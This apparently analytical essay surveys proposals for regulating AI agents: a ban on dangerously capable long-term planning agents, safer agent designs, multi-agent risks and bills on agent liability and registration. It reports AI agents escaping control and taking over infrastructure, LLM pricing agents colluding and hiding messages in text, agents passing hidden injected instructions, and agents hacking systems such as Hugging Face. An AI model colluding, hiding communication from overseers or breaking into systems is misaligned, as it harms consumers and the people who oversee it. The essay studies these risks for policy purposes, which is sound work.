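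The AI Act's closest equivalent is its list of prohibited practices, but those bans apply to selling, supplying or using a system. The Act generally does not regulate research and development before sale, which is when Cohen and colleagues want the law to apply. Their class would therefore need new legislation, and probably agreements with other countries, because a European ban would do little about an agent built elsewhere. Cohen suggests treaties with ways to verify compliance, or restrictions on other countries' access to the resources needed to build such agents.

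### Today's language-model agents

Most current agents run on language models that developers first trained to predict human text and then improved with reinforcement learning. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that such models were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, because most of their ability came from imitating people.

Cohen would exempt pure imitators, however large. A perfect imitator of an office clerk might do extraordinary calculations to predict the clerk's next email, but the email would be about as good as the clerk's. An agent that combines imitation with reinforcement learning doesn't clearly qualify for this exemption, and the definition includes no threshold for how much reinforcement learning would disqualify it. Cohen's description also fits the chatbots of 2024 better than later reasoning models, whose developers relied more on reinforcement learning.

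Developers commonly try to keep the trained model close to the original predictor by penalising behaviour to which the predictor assigns a very low probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty wouldn't reliably control an advanced agent.

The problem arises in new situations. Suppose all the managers at the firm are on holiday on the same day for the first time. A predictor trained on the staff's past behaviour has no data from such a day, so it assigns some probability to the staff rewriting the accounts. An agent that gains reward by rewriting them can then do so at a modest penalty.

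The paper proves a version of this for an idealised predictor that favours simple explanations. After an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly maximal reward with a penalty whose upper limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the goal and the target level of reward. If the whole description took 20 bits (a real one would be longer), the predictor would have to give at least about a millionth of its weight to the possibility that people start maximising reward after the event. Training on more human behaviour helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the complexity of the simplest remaining ones grows extremely slowly.

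The proof concerns an ideal predictor, so the researchers also ran an experiment with a real one, a language model called Mixtral. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and an agent trained with rewards exploited this. They called the result bad but not catastrophic. The full argument also depends on policies with nearly maximal reward being simple in practice, which the experiment didn't confirm. The researchers considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

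Some of today's agents probably meet the definition of a long-term planning agent, at least those trained to succeed at long tasks. Nobody has set the threshold for deciding whether any of them is dangerously capable.

### Keeping the ban narrow

Cohen concedes that a ban would catch some harmless systems, and he isn't optimistic about drawing a tight boundary. A reasonable reading of his proposal would treat these cases as follows:

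| System | Long-term planning agent? | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Software that plans railway timetables years ahead | Yes | None, because it takes too few resources to be dangerous |
| Pure imitator of human writing, of any size | No | None |
| Agent whose reward covers only a short, sealed episode | No | None |
| Language model trained with rewards on long tasks | Probably | Depends on the threshold |
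| Very large agent trained to maximise reward over years | Yes | Prohibited |

The railway software shows how much the ban's scope depends on the capability threshold. The definition of a long-term planning agent includes a lot of ordinary planning software and does not specify how long "long" is. The ban will cover many useful products if the threshold is too low, and may come into effect only after someone has built a dangerous agent if the threshold is too high.

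The definition could also miss dangerous agents. A developer might say that it designed its model only to predict text. Another company could then put the model in a loop that generates plans, compares them and carries out the best one. That company has arguably built a long-term planning agent, but it may have done almost no training itself. A workable law would have to count the computing power used to train the underlying model. Even then, it would miss abilities that come from extra computation while the agent runs, which is Osogami's main complaint about compute thresholds.

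These problems make a narrow ban difficult, though not obviously impossible. Legislators could start with a high threshold and exempt short-horizon agents and pure imitators. Cohen also mentions smaller steps, including export controls on hardware and more transparency about companies' safety tests. He thinks the proposal may need more careful academic study before any legislature passes it.

### Designs that might earn an exemption

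Since 2024, several of the original authors have worked on alternatives to the agents they want to ban. One of them, Michael Cohen, mostly looks for agents that violate the assumptions of his own argument, "with some success", according to LawZero's short profile of him.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that plans ahead to maximise reward but avoids novel schemes. The agent's actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a large loss, such as −100, is possible. Suppose a familiar plan reliably earns 0.9, while the agent estimates that a novel scheme has a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of earning −100. The scheme's expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01, so the agent keeps to the familiar plan.

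The agent hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system, if the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random moments to learn from the mentor. The chance that a random handover starts at a given step falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred at step one million.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that its reward-maximising part will not be the first to cause any sufficiently simple kind of event. For example, if no mentor has ever disabled an audit log, and a short program could recognise that act, the agent won't do it on its own initiative.

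The guarantee depends on having safe mentors, and it doesn't cover harmful acts that take a long program to describe. The underlying model of an ideal agent is also impossible to compute, so engineers could only approximate it. A company couldn't yet use this result to show that a product is safe. But it suggests that a proof about an agent's design might take the agent out of the prohibited class without a behavioural test. The 2024 definition would otherwise ban a sufficiently capable agent of this kind too, because it still plans to maximise long-term reward.

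Bengio and colleagues would rather avoid agents where possible. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals in the world. It could help researchers design experiments, or act as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. If society builds very capable agents anyway, they suggest limiting what an agent knows, what it can do and how far ahead it plans, and adding such a guardrail. These measures look more like conditions for a permitted tier than a ban, although Bengio and colleagues present the guardrail as a pragmatic fallback.

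Kolt has since turned to agents that companies already sell. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses the law and economics of people who act on others' behalf to examine what happens when a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. That approach could apply to the many agents below the threshold for a ban, for which the 2024 proposal offers very little.

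### What happens to the office agent

The office agent would probably be lawful. It makes plans and compares them, and three months might count as a long planning horizon, but nothing about it suggests that it could escape human control and take over infrastructure. The proposed class would give its vendor no duties, whether the agent is buying cardboard or ranking job applicants. Unfair hiring and bad contracts would be left to other rules.

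The result would change if the vendor wanted to run the product on a dangerously capable planning agent. Limiting it to office work, capping its spending or having a manager approve every order wouldn't help. The law would already have stopped the developer from building the agent, so the firm could never buy it.

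## The view that interacting agents should be classified together

A ban on dangerously capable agents would not cover the office agent or the sales agents it bargains with. The ban applies to one agent at a time, as do a grade for autonomy and the AI Act's list of uses. Some researchers think this misses an important kind of risk, because several agents can cause harm together even if each has passed its own assessment. If they are right, a regulator would sometimes need to classify the group.

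Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of these risks in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. When they wrote, groups of advanced agents were still rare, and many worked in controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Their report therefore mostly lists what could go wrong, with examples from real events, earlier research and a few new experiments.

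### How agents can fail together

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Agents with the same goal can fail through miscoordination. Suppose the firm runs two office agents, and both notice that the warehouse is short of boxes. Each orders a full load, which would have been sensible if the other had not done the same.

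Agents with different goals can come into conflict. If several firms' agents predict a cardboard shortage, each may buy early to protect its own firm, and together they cause the shortage. Making every agent follow its owner's goals perfectly wouldn't prevent this, because the owners have different goals.

Collusion is the opposite problem. The agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for instance by keeping prices high.

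The report also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures. The examples here are hypothetical:

| Factor | What it means | Example in the office agent's market |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another doesn't | A sales agent conceals that it has a cheaper grade of cardboard in stock |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the whole group's behaviour | One agent's wrong price estimate spreads to every agent that relies on it |
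| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour bad behaviour | Firms keep whichever agents bluff best |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops | Two buyers' agents keep outbidding each other for the last delivery slot |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | The office agent refuses a good long contract because it can't tell whether the seller will honour it |
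| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that its members lack | One agent can find bank details and another can send invoices, so together they can commit fraud |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attackers | A hijacked sales agent passes hidden instructions to every buyer's agent it meets |

People and companies also bluff, panic and fix prices, and Hammond and colleagues accept that none of these factors is unique to AI. They expect the factors to take different forms in AI systems and need different remedies. One difference is that a developer can run millions of copies of the same agent.

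### What happens when pricing agents meet

The best evidence concerns prices. Economists can calculate what competing sellers would charge in a simple market and compare this with what the agents charge.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices for two rival firms, one agent per firm. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price and then saw the other's price and their own sales and profit. They kept notes from round to round. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should cooperate, and they didn't know that the competitor was a computer. They could communicate only through their prices.

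In the main experiment, which used GPT-4, the agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. The wording of their instructions affected prices a lot. Agents whose instructions simply repeated the importance of profit charged more than agents whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and sometimes more than a monopolist would have. It's hard to see what a regulator would have objected to in either set of instructions.

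Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Over 21 runs, the average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.79 (median 1.72). The competitive price in this market is 1.47, and a monopolist that controlled both firms would charge 1.92.

Fish and colleagues also looked for a cause. In their notes, the GPT-4 agents sometimes warned against starting a price war. The researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with one of these warnings. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is better evidence of a cause than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons don't always explain what it does.

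The most useful result for classification comes from a smaller test in which the two agents had different instructions. The profit-focused agent charged less against the other agent than against a copy of itself. Its price therefore depended partly on its rival, and a description of the agent alone would not have been enough to predict it.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Ordinary pricing software usually ends up charging close to cost there. They tried seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, and 25 of the pairings ended at competitive prices after ten million rounds. (Two of the three exceptions involved the same algorithm, which kept prices near the ceiling when it played a copy of itself, so high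 prices don't require a language model.)

When language-model agents competed against copies of themselves, their prices depended on how the researchers had set them up. Agents that chose a new price every round using the full record of past prices could keep prices high. Agents that worked from a summary, and only occasionally revised a range of prices to draw from, moved towards the competitive price.

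Mixed pairs were less predictable. In some, the agent with the full record posted a high price and its rival learned to price just below it. The high-priced agent then briefly cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. In this way, both sellers could keep their prices above cost without settling on a fixed price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the prompt and the model will miss much of what determines prices.

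Agents can also avoid competition without matching prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a simulated market with several products in which firms choose how much to produce, and the agents divided the market between them. A check on price levels might overlook this form of cooperation. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that a March 2026 paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, describes agents that fixed prices and hid messages in ordinary text, though only in simulations.

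All of these markets are artificial. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out many complications of real markets, and a packaging company's customers can haggle, switch to plastic or wait. The experiments show that capable agents can keep prices high without being told to, but not how often they do so in real markets.

### A risk that neither file records

The demand formula from Fish and colleagues' experiment is simple enough to show how a solo assessment can miss this. Suppose two packaging companies, North and South, sell similar boxes that cost 1 to make. Customers' interest in a box at price *p* is

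*a*(*p*) = e^(4 × (2 − *p*)),

which is 8.33 at a price of 1.47 and 2.23 at a price of 1.80. If North charges *p* and South charges *r*, North sells

100 × *a*(*p*) / (*a*(*p*) + *a*(*r*) + 1)

boxes in a round. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither. This gives North the following results:

| North's price | South's price | Boxes North sells | North's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
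| 1.47 | 1.47 | 47.2 | 22.2 |
| 1.80 | 1.47 | 19.3 | 15.4 |
| 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.8 | 32.7 |
| 1.60 | 1.80 | 60.6 | 36.3 |

Before launch, the vendor of North's agent tests it against a script that always charges 1.47. The agent tries 1.80, earns only 15.4, and goes back to 1.47. Another vendor runs the same test on South's agent and gets the same result. Both vendors truthfully record that their agents charge a competitive price.

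When the two agents then interact, North's agent tries 1.80 again, and this time South's agent matches it, so each earns 32.7 per round. Either could earn 36.3 for one round by cutting its price to 1.60, but if the other responded and both prices slid back to 1.47, each would earn 10.5 less in every later round. Neither agent cuts its price, so customers pay 22% more than they would at 1.47 and buy 82 boxes per round instead of 94.

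The price of 1.80 is an assumption, but it is realistic, since the average in the GPT-5.2 runs was 1.79. Neither vendor lied or cut corners, and the higher price appears in neither file.

A sceptic could say that the vendors ran a bad test. North's agent was always disposed to keep a high price if its rival followed, and that disposition belongs to North's agent alone. Testing the agent against a copy of itself would have revealed it.

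This is a fair reply to the example, but a limited one. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can price competitively against its copy and still help keep prices high against a different agent. A market with 50 different agents has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, not counting variations in their settings. Vendors could test a sample of these, which would be much better than testing against a script. But they couldn't test them all, and a vendor that found a problem would have no power to change the other firm's agent.

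### Linked agents as one system

The European Commission has already proposed assessing some groups of agents together. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat AI systems that form part of a larger one as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft expressly extends this rule to agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

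The rule is mainly meant to prevent evasion. Suppose a vendor splits a hiring product into four agents. One collects applications, one extracts work histories, one checks credentials and one suggests a shortlist. The vendor might argue that the first three do only narrow or preparatory tasks, which Article 6(3) can exempt from the high-risk tier. Under the draft, if the overall product influences key aspects of the hiring decision, none of them is exempt and the vendor has to assess all four as one high-risk system.

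Strictly procedural or preparatory functions can still be exempt if they are separable from the high-risk system and don't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. An agent that books a meeting room after a recruiter has chosen whom to interview should qualify easily. An agent that turns scanned CVs into text is harder to classify. The work sounds procedural, but the shortlisting agent relies on the text, and a scanning error could omit a qualification such as a forklift licence.

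This rule is sensible, though much will depend on what "materially influence" means in such cases. The number of agents no longer affects the legal result, and one risk assessment covers the whole hiring process. Assessors might then notice that the credentials agent's mistakes get worse when the shortlisting agent treats them as facts.

But this rule only determines how to count systems and does not create a tier for interaction. The high-risk purpose must still come from the existing list, which the Commission describes as exhaustive. If the firm replaced its office agent with twenty linked agents that buy cardboard, they might count as one system, but that system would not be high-risk, even though double orders and runaway bidding would remain just as possible.

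### Oversight of the coordinating agent

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) call for a "fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", the software that coordinates several agents.

Hacker and Holweg expect companies to build products from many small agents because small agents are cheaper to build, test and reuse. A coordinator then has to break a task into parts, choose an agent for each, pass information between them, resolve contradictions, check the results and pause for a person's approval. Increasingly, the coordinator is also a language model. They argue that such a coordinating agent has much more power to spread risk through a network than any of the agents it coordinates.

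The group is also a practical place to apply controls. Nobody can watch twenty agents at once, but a manager could set one spending limit for the group and have the coordinator check for duplicate orders. One firm can run a very large number of agents, as OpenAI did in the test where its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Under the AI Act, a coordinating agent is normally a general-purpose AI (GPAI) system, so it has no tier of its own. Hacker and Holweg consider creating a tier for "GPAI agents", meaning widely used agents that other companies build into their own products. Whoever assembled such an agent would have duties modelled on those of general-purpose model developers, adapted to tool use, limits on autonomy and the consequences of long chains of actions.

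There are good arguments for this category:

- It is cheaper to deal with a shared risk once, at the source, than to have every customer assess it.
- The software around a model can create risks that the model's developer never sees.
- A dangerous agent might run on a model too small for the systemic-risk rules.
- Some powerful uses are not on the high-risk list. Hacker and Holweg's example is a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops around the world.

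However, they find the arguments against it stronger for now. Most of the danger comes from the underlying model, whose developer may already have to assess it. Another set of duties would be expensive for the small companies that build agents. Cybersecurity and product liability law also cover part of the problem. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform and that the idea of a base agent largely independent of its model is still more theoretical than empirical.

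The paper's detailed proposals are more modest than its call for a fundamental shift. For autonomous agents in high-risk uses, Hacker and Holweg want mandatory minimum intervals between reviews, a defined scope for each review and written records of the results. They also argue that companies must test agents in the setting where they will work, since testing the parts separately doesn't predict how the whole system will behave. They would leave the new category to the Act's scheduled reviews and ask for guidance and technical standards on agents in the meantime.

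That caution seems reasonable for a coordinator built on one very capable model. It is less convincing for a product that combines several models from different developers, because none of those developers can assess the combination. Hacker and Holweg themselves expect the case for a new category to get stronger as such products spread.

### Agents from different firms

The draft guidelines and the proposals for coordinating agents both assume that somebody put the agents together. In a market, nobody did.

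When the office agent asks for quotes and two sales agents reply, the three agents have three owners and no coordinator. They also have no combined purpose, because the buyer wants a low price and the sellers want a high one. If the sellers' agents settle on 1.80, nobody is the provider of the pair. Selling boxes also isn't a high-risk use, since the only pricing Annex III lists is for life and health insurance. Even for insurance, each insurer's provider would assess its own agent.

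A law requiring the two sellers to assess their agents jointly could easily make matters worse, because the competitors would have to exchange information about their pricing algorithms. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice that companies shouldn't publicly disclose anything about these algorithms, since regulators might treat the disclosure as a form of collusion. Some neutral body would have to run the tests instead.

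If both agents run on the same underlying model, its developer may be the only party connected to both. The Code of Practice doesn't clearly make that developer responsible for harm between agents, which is why Gardhouse and Oueslati want guidance. The developer could at least test how copies of its model behave as competitors, but it wouldn't know how each seller had set up its agent, which matters a great deal in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. The Act's draft technical standards don't fill the gap because, according to Nannini and colleagues, they only partially address transparency across chains of actions involving several parties.

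Hammond and colleagues also suggest other measures, including evaluations with many agents, new kinds of documentation, restrictions on development and deployment, and liability rules for harm that no single system caused. Evaluating agents against diverse opponents is probably the easiest to adopt. A testing institute could keep a collection of rival agents, including one that keeps discounting, one that learns slowly and one that opens with a high price, and publish how each new pricing agent behaves against them. North's file would then record that its agent charges 1.47 against some rivals and 1.80 against others.

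Other proposals, such as the infrastructure that Kolt wants, would change the conditions under which agents interact. Registration would at least show who operates each agent. None of these proposals is a risk tier, and it's hard to see how a tier could work here, because a tier assigns duties to somebody, and each of the two sellers can truthfully say that its own agent passed.

### Whether other laws already apply

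A defender of the AI Act can accept all of this and reply that a product safety law was never meant to regulate market conduct. Companies that bargain, overcharge each other or fix prices are already subject to contract, competition and financial law. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026) reports that UK and EU authorities have each explained how existing rules, including those on consumer protection and competition, may apply to agents.

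The reply works well for contracts, because courts can treat what an agent says as a statement by the firm that uses it. Hacker and Holweg cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada's website chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to present the chatbot as a separate agent and held the airline liable.

EU countries still have different rules on mistakes, and a seller may not know how much the office agent is allowed to spend. Hacker and Holweg suggest EU rules under which a firm is normally bound by its agent's contracts, but no agent may make certain very large commitments on its own, such as selling the firm's core assets. Agents would also carry a machine-readable statement of their authority. If the office agent's statement gave a limit of €10,000 and a sales agent accepted an order for €50,000, the seller should have known the order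 was over the limit and couldn't enforce the contract. This would prevent many disputes between agents with different owners, without classifying either agent.

However, it would do nothing about the boxes bought at 1.80. The office agent had authority to buy them, and both sides got what they agreed to. The firm objects that the sellers weren't really competing.

Competition law is less well prepared for that. If two agents exchange messages and agree on a price, their owners may have formed a cartel, and blaming the software is unlikely to excuse them. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior US antitrust official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But the agents in their experiment did not exchange messages. EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between competitors, but generally allows each firm to adapt independently to its rivals' prices.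 Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for this reason.

The economist Timo Klein, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned in 2020 that price-fixing that algorithms learn on their own could be very difficult to prosecute, since firms might not even know what strategy their software had learned. Even a careful owner might not find out by asking the software. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't.

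One could answer that two agents should be allowed to watch each other and keep their prices at 1.80, since two human managers may lawfully do the same. The law allows this among people partly because it can hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors. Allowing it would become costly for consumers if agents made high prices much more common. But whether to keep allowing it is a question for competition law, and classifying each agent as high-risk wouldn't settle it.

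Financial law offers a more useful model, because it regulates the marketplace as well as the traders. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, firms that trade by algorithm must have controls on their systems, and exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move too sharply. Hammond and colleagues also recommend learning from financial regulation. An online marketplace for packaging could similarly be required to monitor how the agents on it interact, but when agents negotiate by email, there is no marketplace operator to regulate.

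In that case a competition authority would have to look at the prices. The office agent's firm sees only its own quotes, so it can't tell whether 1.80 is a high price or just what boxes cost this year. An authority with records from the whole industry could check whether prices rose after the sellers switched to agents.

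## The view that agents need separate rules outside the risk tiers

Several lawmakers want to regulate agents without first assigning them to a risk tier, much as competition authorities can act against a cartel without deciding which tier its software belongs in. Their proposals cover who may send an agent to a website, how a company should keep track of the agents on its network, and who is liable when an agent breaks into a computer. The European Commission's proposed consumer rules for software that makes contracts take a similar approach. The proposals below come from the US Congress and Estonia.

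### Duties to the user

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a discussion draft of 29 June 2026, would give people a right to use agents on large online platforms and would regulate those agents in return. The draft calls them "custodial user agents", meaning software agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

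The definition doesn't mention planning or autonomy, so a simple script that renews a subscription might qualify if its owner had authorised it properly. A very capable agent deployed secretly probably wouldn't qualify, which means the draft mostly describes agents that already behave well.

Anyone who operates or offers such an agent must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, before the agent uses a platform's interface. This includes people who run an agent only for themselves. The agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It must also keep real-time records and can't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

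No contract can waive these duties. Suppose the office agent buys boxes from a marketplace that pays the agent's vendor a commission, although the same boxes cost less elsewhere. The purchase would breach the draft even if the vendor's terms of service allowed it.

The draft is less clear about who would be responsible for a single bad purchase. It places the duties on the agent itself and requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, but it attributes violations to the provider only when they form a "pattern or practice."

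The vetting is also fairly light. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they comply, and it or an independent certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance. According to CyberScoop, the FTC could deregister a provider that broke the rules but couldn't bar platforms from using it. The draft does let platforms refuse unregistered providers.

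Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The law firm points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" picks a much more expensive one than the user expected. The bill also doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and deal with a platform as if they were the user. This looks like a serious omission, because such an agent would never need the special interface the scheme depends on.

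Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the draft as a consumer protection measure for online shopping. Its duties are owed to the user, so they would do little for a seller on the other side of a deal or for the cleaners whom the office agent ranks. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports a further worry that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies.

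### Agents that a company doesn't know it has

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler are more concerned about agents that nobody has authorised. Their Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 9 September 2026, would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for discovering, verifying and controlling agents.

Under the standards described in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), an organisation would keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems and verify who built and operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word. It would also monitor agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside their approved limits, and be able to revoke an agent's access at any time.

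Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that NIST would have a year after enactment to produce the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. But federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Their duty would begin when they acquire or use an agent, whatever its task.

The sponsors' release says that employees can activate agents, vendors can deploy them, and other companies' software can contain them, but it doesn't define an agent. An inventory is unreliable if the people compiling it disagree on what to count. If the firm's spreadsheet program has a built-in assistant that can also send emails, one administrator might list it and another might not.

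IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". This exaggerates the bill's reach, because drivers have to get a licence, while most companies could ignore the standards. The comparison is more accurate about what identification can achieve, since a number plate helps a crash victim find out who was responsible but won't prevent the crash.

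### Estonia's agent codes

Estonia's economy ministry plans to amend the Public Information Act so that people can register an agent that acts for them and obtain a code for it, according to *Cybernetica arendusjuht*, an interview published by the country's public broadcaster, ERR. Registration would be voluntary. ERR describes agents as programs that operate independently and find their own ways to solve the tasks a person gives them.

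The original proposal would have given agents personal identification codes like those of Estonian residents, which raised the question of whether the state meant to treat software as a person. According to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, the revised plan instead gives the human user an additional code, and the user remains responsible for the agent's actions. Anyone dealing with the agent could look up the code in a central database to see on whose behalf it was acting. At first, only private individuals would be able to register agents, and only one each.

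ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes an Estonian e-resident who has Claude manage his bank accounts and deal with the tax authority, and who only occasionally enters a security code himself. The bank and the tax authority may have no reliable way to tell his actions from Claude's.

But it isn't clear that a code would solve this. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, submitted 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argues that registration is useless unless the agent can also prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card. A person can already connect their card to the computer running the agent and give the agent the PIN codes. The agent can then deal with any authority as that person, and an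 entry in a voluntary register wouldn't prevent this.

Ansper sees more value in a system that lets people limit the powers they give an agent. He also objects that the government is writing the law before it has a technical solution, so it can't know whether registration is necessary. The objection is strong because the right legal duties depend on whether the code is just a label or part of a secure login.

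Ats Albre, the head of Estonia's information technology association, asked who is liable when an agent submits a user's data to the state. He thinks the user should have final responsibility but finds the bill on registering AI agents unclear, according to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*.

The government allowed only 12 days for consultation, and practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised the bill, as Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) reports. By the deadline, the Government Office had approved it but no ministry had. The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, planned to send it to parliament in early November and said it might still change.

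### Liability for hacking

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed holding companies responsible for the damage their agents cause. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill had not passed when the law firm Dickinson Wright analysed it on 9 November.

The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Suppose the office agent finds a supplier's password on a public web page and logs in to see what other customers pay for boxes. The manager asked only for savings, so a prosecutor would have trouble showing that she intended a break-in.

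As MeriTalk summarises the bill, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, but failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting these offences.

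The firm's liability depends largely on whether the agent's recklessness counts or the user's. In law, recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and it is hard to say what that would mean for software. Hawley's own description is easier to apply. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". A court could then ask whether the manager had ignored a warning or given the agent far more access than it needed.

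For developers, "reason to know" could cover a large part of the industry, since a model that writes and runs software well can often find security holes too. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, said that agents often do too much too quickly for detailed human supervision, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A jury might have to decide whether such monitoring is enough.

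The bill looks unlikely to pass. President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation, and Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

### Rules that need no prediction

The argument for these measures is that they apply without anyone having to say beforehand what an agent is for. If the office agent breaks into a supplier's server, the Hawley-Murphy bill would apply whether the agent was buying cardboard or ranking cleaners. Its vendor couldn't defend itself by saying that the instructions mentioned only office work. Regulators also wouldn't have to grade the agent's autonomy.

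Rules about conduct also work well when circumstances change after sale. When the manager switches off approvals and stops reading the weekly summaries, the agent's stated purpose stays the same, but the firm is now running it less carefully. A court can take that into account without reclassifying the agent.

A supplier can't sue until it knows whose agent was on its server, which is a good reason to combine identification with liability. But a voluntary register will mostly contain agents whose owners have nothing to hide. The standards in the Stop Rogue AI Act may be more useful, since an organisation would look for agents on its own network whether or not anyone had declared them.

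These rules still require some prediction. A developer must assess how well its agent can hack to know which safeguards are reasonable, and an agent under Warner's draft must avoid reasonably foreseeable harm. But compared with Annex III, the rules depend less on the product's future uses and more on its abilities.

### What counts as an agent

These proposals describe agents so differently that the office agent fits only some of the descriptions. The table also lists the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill text from July whose definition of a "bot" expressly includes AI agents.

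| Measure | What it covers | Result for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform | Perhaps covered on a huge marketplace; not covered on a packaging company's own portal |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents on an organisation's systems; no definition in the sponsors' release | Listed in the inventory if the firm is a federal contractor or adopts the standards |
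| AI Agent Accountability Act | Agents that cause hacking damage; Hawley calls agents products | Relevant if it breaks into a supplier's server |
| Estonia's bill | Programs that independently carry out a person's task, in ERR's description | No code, because companies can't register agents at first |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website | Covered, along with the manager's web browser |

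The last definition will not become outdated quickly, but only because it covers almost everything that connects to the internet. Warner's definition is narrower, so it is easier to avoid. Even on a huge marketplace, the firm might not be able to use the right of delegation, because the draft's heading describes it as an individual's right. In Estonia, the manager might register the office agent as her own, but her entry in the database would then make it look as if she were buying the cardboard for herself.

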